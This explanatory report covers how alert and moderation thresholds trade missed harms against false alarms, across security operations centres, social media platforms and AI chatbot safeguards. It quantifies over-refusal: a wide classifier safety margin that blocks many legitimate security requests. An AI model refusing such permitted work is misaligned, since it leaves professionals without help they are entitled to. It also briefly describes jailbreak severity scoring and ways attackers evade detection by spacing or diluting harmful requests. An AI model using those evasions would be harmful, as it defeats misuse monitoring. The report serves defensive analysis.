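The precision of these alerts depends on what counts as a true alert. About one in 13,000 is true if only successful attacks count, but more than one in four is true if failed attacks count too. An AI company faces the same choice when its chatbot refuses a user's request for help with a weapon. The request did no harm, but it may reveal what the user intends, so the company should count refused requests separately.

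The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 came from just one. In that attack, the intruder entered a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan other machines. The first alert appeared within two minutes of the break-in, but nearly three and a half hours passed before an analyst blocked the server. One of the other attacks raised a single alert. A SOC that measured recall by counting alerts could miss that attack and still report 99.9% recall.

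The network alerts did not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, which users or other parties noticed. One of the four intruders had installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The SOC then wrote a new rule, which later detected someone mining from an internal account.

Finding the benign triggers took a lot of manual work. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a test scanner that an SOC member had set up without documenting it. The shares in the table may not hold elsewhere, because the centre has an unusually open network and the data leave out alerts from individual computers.

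In earlier interviews for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), 18 SOC staff complained about the volume of alerts but not about false positives. The number of benign triggers may explain this odd result, since people may not see a correct match with a harmless explanation as the tool's mistake.

### Where the repeated figures come from

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from a lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites the paper as evidence that empirical studies report false-positive rates near 99%, but the paper did not measure such a rate. In its survey, one participant said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

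Other figures are just as hard to interpret. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues, 2025) repeats a finding that SOCs ignore 62% of alerts, but doesn't explain how this was measured. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier work claiming that a typical SOC may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, 51% of them false. The Illinois centre received about ten times as many network alerts, so a figure for a "typical" SOC means little unless we know what it counts as an alert.

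Some widely reported numbers come from companies that sell security tools. Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023) covers a survey of 2,000 analysts by the vendor Vectra AI, which estimates that sorting alerts by hand costs $3.3 billion a year in the United States. A 2022 report by another vendor, Orca Security, found that 79% of respondents had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day, according to Security Magazine. That figure measures a backlog, so the same alert can be counted on many days. Vendors have an interest in showing that the problem is large, so the Illinois log is better evidence on volume, even though it covers only one site.

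### Why severity labels rank poorly

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of practitioners used severity ratings to decide how to process alerts. Whoever writes a detection rule usually chooses its rating. Sigma, a common rule format, has five levels, from informational to critical. Every alert from a rule gets the same level, whether an intruder or the company's own scanner triggered it. With only five levels, many alerts in a queue of thousands have the same rating.

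In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested how well severity separates true alerts from false ones in eight sets of labelled alerts. The average AUROC was 0.72, and on three of the eight sets it was at or near chance level (0.5). In one set with 51 true alerts among 1,819, an analyst who read the 10% with the highest severity would find about 8 of the 51, compared with about 5 in a random 10%.

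Severity levels also mean different things in different products. A company that merges alerts from several classifiers will have the same problem if one team rates as "high" what another would rate as "medium".

### Adding up weak signals

Risk-based alerting, which practitioners have used since about 2018, looks at a machine or user instead of a single alert. The security software company Splunk and its users popularised it. The usual procedure has four steps:

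1. The system collects every alert, including those too weak for anyone to read.
2. It gives each alert a number of risk points, often based on severity.
3. It raises or lowers the points according to how important the machine or user is.
4. It adds up the points for each machine or user over a set period, and alerts an analyst if the total crosses a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 100 points in 24 hours. The points are invented, but Uetz and colleagues use the same three events as an example.

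| Time | Event on one computer | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | PDF reader crashes | 20 | 20 |
| 11:30 | Someone creates a new user account | 35 | 55 |
| 15:10 | Computer sends out an unusual amount of data | 50 | 105 |

None of these events would justify an investigation alone, but together they could mean that a malicious document infected the computer and an intruder is now stealing files, so the analyst gets all three in one case. A faulty PDF reader that crashes five times would also reach 100 points, so many SOCs use rules that count the different kinds of alert a machine has raised.

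One company that adopted the method reported that the share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%, and another reported that the number of alerts fell by 80%. These are practitioners' accounts without a controlled comparison, and a fall in alerts is an improvement only if the company still detects attacks.

### Testing five ideas about risk

Uetz and colleagues published the first systematic test in September 2026. Their eight datasets held between 170 and 23,116 alerts each, and the share of true alerts ranged from under 1% to 98%. One dataset came from a real company's servers, with a simulated attack added, and the other seven came from test networks with simulated users.

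The researchers ranked all the alerts by risk instead of setting a threshold, so they could see how many true alerts an analyst would find in any given amount of time. They tested five hypotheses about what makes an alert risky. Four of these depend on time, and the researchers tested them with periods of a minute, an hour and a day. The table gives the best average for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | An alert is riskier if... | Period | Average AUROC |
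|---|---|---|---|
| Rule level | its rule has a higher severity | – | 0.72 |
| Accumulation | the same machine has many alerts around that time | 1 minute | 0.81 |
| Variety | different rules fire on the same machine around that time | 1 hour | 0.87 |
| Rarity | alerts of its type seldom occur | 1 day | 0.48 |
| Aperiodicity | alerts of its type don't recur at regular intervals | 1 day | 0.57 |
| All five combined | the weighted average of the five scores is higher | Mixed | 0.92 |

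To test the combination fairly, the researchers evaluated it on each dataset using the weights that worked best on the others. Variety got the most weight, about 44% on average.

In the dataset with the lowest share of attacks, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The top 10% of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, while the top 10% of the severity ranking contained about 29. An analyst who stopped after the top 10% of the combined ranking would miss one true alert and read roughly 880 false alerts instead of 9,142. The analyst would still read about 20 false alerts for every true one.

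In the main results, the system scores each alert using later alerts as well as earlier ones, so with a one-hour window it has to wait half an hour. When the researchers let it use only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity. They call this drop manageable, but it removes most of the advantage over severity for a SOC that needs an immediate ranking. The delay would matter less for routine misuse review, where a case may wait for hours anyway.

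The poor result for rarity may be due more to the data than to the idea. On the set where 98% of alerts were true, attacks were the common case, so rarity ranked them almost last, with an AUROC of 0.02. It scored 0.99 on the set with the lowest share of attacks, but did worse than chance on the set with the next lowest. Yang and colleagues found that the three successful attacks they could examine all produced unusually rare combinations of alerts. Three attacks are too few to establish whether rarity works, but it deserves another test on realistic traffic.

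An intruder who knows about the method could leave long gaps between the steps of an attack to evade it, but this would only partly work because one step often sets off several rules at once. The researchers showed that the ranking could reduce how much analysts have to read, but they did not test it with analysts, so they have not shown that analysts would catch more attacks.

### Ranking incidents for live customers

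Microsoft uses a related system in its Defender security product for tens of thousands of customers. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe how it ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts. The system breaks each incident into signals, such as the detection rule, the attack technique and whether an important machine is involved. It then adds up a score for each signal:

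signal's score = rarity × repetition × expert adjustment

Rarity is the logarithm of how uncommon the signal is across all customers' incidents. A signal found in one incident in 10 gets about 2.3, and one found in one in 10,000 gets about 9.2. Each repeat of a signal adds less than the one before. In an incident of average size, a signal that appears once counts as 1, one that appears ten times counts as 2.5, and the count never reaches 3 however often the signal repeats. Ten copies of the common signal therefore score about 5.8 (2.5 × 2.3), less than the 9.2 for a single copy of the rare one. Experts can multiply a signal's score by anything from 0.1 to 2, mostly to lower the scores of rare but unimportant signals.

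Freitas and colleagues had security researchers read the whole incident queue at each of 1,000 customer organisations and pick the incidents that deserved attention first. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten matched the researchers' choices, compared with 52.1% when incidents were ranked by severity and 46.7% when they were ranked by number of alerts. Without the expert adjustments, the system's match rate was 79.3%. The researchers did not see the system's scores, but they may share the views of the experts who set the adjustments.

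The evidence from customers is weaker. Analysts looked at the details of 5.8% more of the system's top ten incidents than of the top ten by severity. But the live queue used the system's order by default, analysts kept that order in 97.4% of sessions, and people tend to open what they see first. The study doesn't report how many attacks analysts missed under either ranking.

### Closing alerts automatically

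A ranking system leaves every incident in the queue, although analysts may never reach the lowest-ranked ones. Other systems close alerts without showing them to anyone. AACT (Automated Alert Classification and Triage) learns from analysts' past decisions, dismisses alerts that look clearly benign and moves critical ones up the queue. TEQ (That Escalated Quickly) predicts whether an alert or an incident will need action. Eckhoff and colleagues describe both as ways to filter or rank alerts before an analyst looks at them. Wei and colleagues write that AACT reduces workload with few missed threats.

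In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues give figures for similar systems. DeepCASE groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can label a whole group at once. In tests on company data, it reduced the workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Some of the survey team built a screening system that found 99.6% of highly critical alerts at one organisation. Filters in live use typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of malicious alerts.

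Language models can now investigate an alert before closing it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested such a system on 1,247 alerts. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier approach, and sent only 18.4% of all alerts on for investigation. At about 11 cents an alert, the system would cost roughly $1,500 a day to run on the nearly 14,000 alerts that the Illinois centre didn't block automatically.

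The paper also reports that 99.3% of the dismissed alerts were benign, but where successful attacks are as rare as in Illinois, a program that dismissed every alert would score higher on this measure. The share and type of attacks missed are more informative. The system caught 217 of 220 alerts from the two most common kinds of attack but missed all three alerts for a rarer kind. Three alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but a company worried about rare and serious misuse would need to test those cases specifically.

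### Learning from analysts' mistakes

Systems such as AACT treat an analyst's decision as the right answer. Suppose 100 real attacks raise alerts, and analysts escalate 70 and wrongly close 30. A model that copied the analysts perfectly would have 100% recall when tested against their decisions, but it would find only 70 of the attacks. A low miss rate in such a test therefore means that the model rarely disagrees with the analysts. Once the model closes alerts by itself, nobody will review attacks like those 30 unless the company has people read a sample of the closed alerts.

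Analysts can make the gap worse by adding exceptions to detection rules to silence false alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of rules. An exception that made sense for one old server may later hide an attack.

Little is known about how often analysts are right. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents and compares this with a detection rate of 85–90% for human analysts. It attributes the human figure to "SOC operational data" without citing a study, so the comparison is weak.

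Only a few of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed tested a system in a working SOC. Researchers can get better evidence by inserting artificial attacks into the alert stream and checking what analysts report. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes such an experiment, with two set-ups that differ only in the number of false alerts. An AI company could plant conversations to test both its reviewers and the system that closes alerts automatically.

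### Adding up misuse scores over an account

Someone planning an attack may ask one innocent-looking question a day, and no single conversation will reach the middle tier. Adding up an account's weak alerts could reveal the pattern, and would make use of the bottom tier, which is too large for anyone to read. But harmless people who use the chatbot heavily also accumulate alerts.

Suppose a company sends an account to review after three alerts in a month. At the low threshold in the earlier example, the classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent, the chances are:

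| User | Conversations a month | Harmful ones | Chance of three or more alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user, harmless | 10 | 0 | About 1 in 70,000 |
| Heavy user, harmless | 1,000 | 0 | 88% |
| Light user, harmful | 10 | 3 | 74% |

The harmless heavy user is more likely to be flagged than the harmful light user, and would be flagged nearly every month. Similarly, in Illinois, 2.3% of the targeted addresses accounted for 55% of the alerts in an expanded count of attack attempts, partly because some of those addresses ran services open to the public.

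The company could instead compare each account's alerts with the number expected for its level of use. This would protect heavy users, but it would also let an attacker make harmful conversations harder to detect by mixing them with ordinary ones. A harmless user with 1,000 conversations should have about five alerts, and fewer than one such user in 4,000 would reach 15 by chance. Someone who added three harmful conversations to 1,000 ordinary ones would have about eight alerts, but 13% of harmless heavy users would have at least that many.

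Counting different kinds of signal should work better than counting alerts, as it did in the test by Uetz and colleagues. If a system discounted repeats as Microsoft's does, the would-be novelist's 14 alerts about the same stadium scene would count as fewer than three. A user who asks about the stadium's guards, then about buying a gun without a background check, then about the date of the next full house has raised three different concerns. Counting kinds of signal also produces false positives, though. A safety researcher or a crime reporter may ask about every category of harm in a week, and a company-wide account combines the questions of hundreds of people. The total for a shared account means little unless its individual users can be separated.

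For these reasons, a high total should only put an account in the review queue, and the reviewer should see the conversations behind it. A single conversation with an explicit plan for violence should go straight to urgent review, whatever the account's total. The company also has to decide how long points last. If they expire quickly, a patient attacker can wait and start again from zero, but keeping them longer means storing weak and mostly false suspicions about millions of people. Someone who opens a new account for each conversation will never build up a total unless the company can link the accounts through a payment card or a device.

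## Social media platforms: threshold changes and transparency data

Social media platforms sort far more items than any security operations centre, and their classifiers often act on a post before anyone has read it. The platforms have changed their thresholds several times and published some of the results. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves, so they depend on what each company chose to count.

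### How a post reaches a reviewer

Facebook's reviewers once worked mainly through posts that users had reported. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) describes a newer process, in which Facebook may automatically remove posts that its systems score as nearly certain to break the rules. Posts with less certain scores go into a queue for reviewers. Posts with still lower scores stay up, and reviewers normally see them only if a user reports them.

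According to Meta (2024), Facebook orders its review queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's explanation includes no formula, but a simple one would multiply the three. Suppose one post is 90% likely to be an insult, has a severity of 1 and will get 200 more views. Another is 30% likely to be a call for violence, has a severity of 20 and will get 50,000 more views. The first scores 180 and the second 300,000, so reviewers should read the second first, even though it probably isn't a call for violence. A chatbot conversation usually has only one reader, so the nearest equivalent to spread is how soon the user could act.

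Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company also uses language models to take posts out of the queue when it is highly confident that they are harmless. Before Meta launches a new classifier, it logs the decisions the classifier would have made on current posts, and reviewers check them. An AI company could test a new threshold the same way.

The share of decisions that software makes alone varies by type of violation. In the European Union in the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of users' posts, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). It made only 11% of the removals for violence and incitement, the category closest to the would-be novelist's question.

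### Comments on either side of a threshold

A company that deletes threatening comments may want to know whether deletion changes how people behave. Comparing people whose comments it deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because the first group was already more hostile. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), one of whom worked at Meta, found a fairer comparison in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*.

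A Facebook classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one threshold, so viewers see it only if they choose to show all comments. If the score is above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author. Comments just above a threshold are almost the same as those just below it, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the intervention. Comparing the two groups in this way is called a regression discontinuity design.

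The threshold doesn't determine every deletion, because users report some comments below it and other systems protect some above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if that chance rose from 20% to 70% and later violations fell by 0.05 per user, the effect of a deletion would be 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations.

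The study used 412 million public comments that American adults posted in English between June and August 2022. In this table, a violation is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Comments near the deletion threshold | Later behaviour | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Violations in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
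| In threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| By first-time offenders | Violations within 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| By first-time offenders | Posts and comments within 7 days | 13.0 | −4.6 |

In the short threads, violations also fell among people who hadn't written the deleted comment. In longer threads, deletion had no significant effect. First-time offenders still had fewer violations after 28 days, but by then the drop in their overall activity was no longer significant. They seem to have gone back to commenting while breaking the rules less often.

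Hiding comments had no significant effect on later behaviour, even though the researchers had several times as much data on hiding as on deletion. Deletion did change behaviour, possibly because only deletion comes with a warning. Hiding still reduces how many people see a comment, but the study didn't measure this.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked that scores did not bunch on one side of a threshold and that users on both sides had behaved similarly beforehand. Both checks support a causal interpretation. But the results apply only near the thresholds Facebook used, and they compare deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment alone. Violations are also an imperfect outcome measure because Facebook's systems detect many of them, and some users may have learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier misses.

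An AI company could use this design to test whether warning a user prevents later misuse. Results near the threshold are the right ones for deciding whether to move it slightly, since a small move affects only those cases. The company would have difficulty getting enough cases, because the seven-day estimate for first-time offenders used about 162,000 people, whereas the top tier in the worked example gets 40 alerts a day.

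### YouTube removes more

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, or let its software remove more videos without review and accept more mistakes. It chose the second option, and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

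YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, as TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the figures for appeals:

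| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. If the kinds of video that YouTube was already removing drew the same appeals as before, about 75% of the extra appeals succeeded. The removals YouTube made only because it had relaxed its standard were therefore probably wrong much more often than removals overall. Similarly, alerts just above a tier's threshold are wrong more often than the tier's average alert.

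The number of mistaken removals is unknown because fewer than 3% of all removals led to an appeal. The error rate was 1.4% if only the reinstated videos were removed by mistake, but half if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. YouTube also changed who had a reason to appeal when it stopped giving most creators a strike, a formal penalty against their channel, for videos that software removed without human review. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says the company changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, so part of the increase may be due to the new counting method.

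These figures reflect some of the harm from removing content more broadly, but none of the benefit. YouTube didn't report by how much people's exposure to harmful material fell, and the pandemic had also changed what people uploaded and watched. Withholding strikes was still a sensible precaution, because a company that has to act on weaker evidence than usual can make the penalty milder.

### Meta removes less

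In January 2025, by contrast, Meta raised its thresholds for automatic removal, sometimes required several reviews before a removal, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. It kept searching automatically for illegal content and serious violations but began to rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as calling the changes a trade-off and saying that the company would "catch less bad stuff".

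Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

Fewer mistakes don't prove that the remaining decisions are better, because a platform that removes less will make fewer mistakes anyway, as Social Media Today points out. If a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, and then halves both numbers, its precision stays at 85%. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50%, so the first halving of mistakes could be mostly due to fewer removals.

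Precision has probably improved a little. The estimate for December 2024 implies 80–90%, though Meta may not have measured it in the same way as the later figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision as more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026.

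Meta measures the harm it misses by prevalence, which Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) describes as the likelihood that someone sees a violating post the company missed. Meta estimates prevalence by having people label samples of content. Each of its reports since the change has described prevalence as largely stable in most areas, but violent and graphic content on Facebook is an exception.

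| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

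Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, which is easy to miss when each report compares only neighbouring quarters. Meta attributed a further rise in spring 2025 directly to its changes to reduce mistakes. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the whole increase those changes caused, because labelling, detection systems and world events changed too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that Meta will also use AI to measure prevalence, which will make later comparisons even harder.

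Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Some critics had feared much worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. But Meta had also changed its hate speech rules, so posts that used to count as violations may no longer count. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had made many mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had censored LGBTQ+ content.

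An AI company that raises a threshold could avoid much of this confusion by applying the new threshold to a random half of its traffic for a few weeks, keeping the rules and labelling the same, and having reviewers read samples from both halves. For the most serious harms, it could keep acting at the old threshold for all traffic and only log what the new one would have missed.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

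The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Companies used to choose their own formats for these reports. The first reports in a common template cover the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports from eight platforms.

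The table gives the figures for six of them. The last column can be calculated from the other three if all three describe the same set of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Facebook | 100%, rounded | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
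| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

YouTube's recall of 0.15% and TikTok's 93.8% are hard to compare because the two companies seem to have measured different things. YouTube's figures fit a sample in which about 1% of items broke the rules, so software that removed nothing would also have been about 98.9% accurate. TikTok's figures fit a sample made up almost entirely of violations, such as posts that its systems had already flagged. That kind of sample can't show how much harm the systems missed. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one sample, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported.

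A company's own figures can also change abruptly. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but the figure in the common template six months later was 91.8%. The drop is more likely to reflect a change of definition than a tenfold rise in errors.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. Excluding ads, YouTube reported about 30 million moderation actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database held only 170,000. X reported 21 million such actions and had recorded none in the database. X marked nearly all the decisions it did record as made without automation, although it had acted on most of the posts the day they appeared.

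The template's measures cover only automated systems, so they don't show whether human reviewers make fewer mistakes than those systems. Meta's report on Facebook for early 2025 allows a rough comparison, because it breaks down automated removals and appeals by type of violation.

| Violation | Removals made by software | Appeals that succeeded | Removals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
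| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |

Appeals succeeded less often where human reviewers had made most of the decisions. This could mean that human reviewers are more accurate, or that the reviewer who hears an appeal tends to interpret an ambiguous threat the same way as the first. Nudity is easier to judge than an ambiguous threat, so a mistake is easier to prove. The choice of measure also matters. For spam, more than a quarter of appeals succeeded, but so few users appealed that Meta reversed only 1% of removals.

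Appeals are an incomplete record of mistakes on every platform. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the law, but people who think they were treated unfairly are more likely to appeal, and others may find it too difficult. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's procedure for challenging decisions falls short of the law. Appeals by authors also don't cover harmful posts that stayed up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that accepts disputes about such posts, but the people who bring them are not a random sample either.

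### One threshold, unequal errors

Meta's report also gives an overturn rate for each official EU language, meaning the share of automated actions on Facebook posts that Meta later reversed. The rate was 5.9% for Slovenian, 10.7% for English, 18.5% for German, 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any language. Meta doesn't explain the difference, but the overall figure may include accounts and ads, where reversals are rarer.

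A high overturn rate for a language may mean that the classifier makes more mistakes in it, or that its speakers appeal more often. A low rate may mean that nobody competent in the language reviewed the decisions. The Danish study *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and X had no Danish-speaking moderators.

Errors can be unequal even if a classifier works equally well in two languages. Suppose each language has a million posts, with 10,000 harmful posts in the first and 1,000 in the second. The classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1% in both.

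| | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 6,000 | 990 | 86% |
| Second language | 600 | 999 | 38% |

A harmless post is equally likely to be removed in either language, but most removals in the second language are wrong. The company can't give both languages the same precision, recall and false positive rate unless its classifier is perfect or harmful posts are equally common in both.

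If mistakes are equally harmful in two languages, decision theory favours acting at the same *probability* of harm in both. A score of 0.9 may mean a 90% probability in one language and 60% in the other, so applying the same standard requires two score thresholds. This is the best argument for separate thresholds, which are a form of calibration and give no group special treatment.

There are also good arguments against separate thresholds. A small language may have too few labelled posts to calibrate a threshold reliably. Abusive users may switch to whichever language has the most lenient threshold. Separate thresholds suit languages better than ethnic groups or sexual minorities, because a company would have to guess which users belong to such a group and then treat them differently. And if a classifier can't tell gay users' reclaimed use of a slur from its use as an attack, a higher threshold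 will also leave more of the attacks in place, many of them aimed at gay users.

On balance, companies should calibrate by language where they have enough verdicts. Where they don't, or where the classifier ranks posts badly, they should send more cases to reviewers who know the language and remove fewer posts automatically. AI companies should also check this, since a reviewer who reads the would-be novelist's questions in translation could easily miss that they are about a thriller.

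### What review costs the reviewer

Reviewing also exposes people to threats, abuse and images of violence. Meta says in its report that the companies supplying its reviewers must offer psychological support, including individual and group sessions and a service available day and night. Its description of this support includes no figures on how reviewers fare, so the harm to them is hard to estimate, but leaving it out of the calculation amounts to assuming there is none.

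In the earlier example, a routine review cost 100 and was worthwhile when the probability of harm was at least 1.25%. Suppose reading disturbing material adds a cost of 500. If only the harmful items are disturbing, the threshold rises only to 1.33% (100 ÷ 7,500), because few alerts near the threshold are harmful. If every item in the queue is disturbing, it rises to 7.5% (600 ÷ 8,000). Every item could be disturbing in a queue of videos of killings, for example, where the reviewer has to decide whether each one is news or propaganda.

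Reviewers who work only on the top tier see more of the worst material per hour. Meta plans to give more routine work to AI and concentrate its reviewers on the most sensitive cases, which could reduce total exposure but make the remaining jobs harder. A company can rotate reviewers between tiers and limit how much graphic material each person sees in a day.

Software can reduce reviewers' exposure to harmful material without lowering recall. King and Gotimer mention that automation spares Facebook's reviewers from judging identical reports repeatedly, and Meta matches new posts against copies of material it has already removed. Second reviews and planted test cases increase reviewers' exposure. For the most graphic categories, a company could plant written cases instead of images and ask for a second review only when the first reviewer is unsure or the penalty is severe.

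## AI developers: published safeguards and the Tumbler Ridge case

AI developers have published much more about the software that blocks requests than about the people who review alerts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has listed the kinds of request its classifiers should stop and reported how often one of its systems refuses harmless questions. OpenAI has described how a flagged conversation can end in a report to the police, but has given few figures. Of the human decisions, outsiders know most about one OpenAI made in June 2025 about a user who later killed eight people.

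### Four categories of cyber request

Attackers and defenders often need the same help with computer security, and a request that could serve either side is called "dual use." Blocking every question about hacking would therefore mostly block defenders. Anthropic instead trained the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to sort cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
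|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, turning a flaw into a working exploit | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

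The four categories lead to only two responses, so a blocked user may not know whether her request was prohibited or high-risk. The distinction matters because Anthropic expects to block high-risk work until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate, but it announced no such exception for ransomware.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests and calls this the safety margin. A classifier that blocked requests only from the edge of high-risk work onward would let some of that work through, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It has decided that missing a dangerous request is much worse than refusing a harmless one, but its account of the margin doesn't quantify how much worse, or give the number of harmless requests it blocks.

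An invented example shows how much a wider margin can cost.

| Type of request | Requests a day | Blocked with a narrow margin | Blocked with a wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited or high-risk | 1,000 | 900 | 990 |
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 900 | 4,500 |
| Benign | 90,000 | 450 | 2,700 |

The wide margin stops 90 more dangerous requests and 5,850 more acceptable ones, or 65 acceptable requests for each dangerous one. That could be reasonable if all 90 came from attackers, but many dangerous requests come from professionals doing their jobs. If only 9 of the 90 came from attackers, Anthropic would refuse about 660 legitimate requests for each attacker's request it stopped.

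The boundary between high and low risk can also move when user behavior hasn't changed. Anthropic treats a search for software flaws as high-risk if it could find flaws that other widely available models would miss. When a rival releases a better model, some of those searches become low-risk, and the classifier needs an update.

Anthropic has drafted a separate scale for jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak makes a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak rates 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, but it would have rated higher in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes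 no other tool could find it.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but never lower. This protects against underrating a new danger. However, hospitals found it hard to move drug alerts down a tier, and a rule against lowering levels could slowly fill the top ones with jailbreaks that don't belong there.

### Asking who the user is

The safety margin mostly affects people who work in security. Anthropic acknowledges in its help page *Cyber Verification Program* that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, although it lists taking malware apart to see how it works among the benign uses for Fable 5. Professionals whose work the classifiers block can apply for less restricted access.

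Verification gives Anthropic information that a classifier can't get from a prompt. Suppose one in 20 people who ask Claude for a working exploit intends harm, but only one in 1,000 verified professionals does. The same request is then 50 times less likely to come from an attacker if the user is verified. Using a different threshold for each group corrects for the difference in base rates, as it did for languages on social media.

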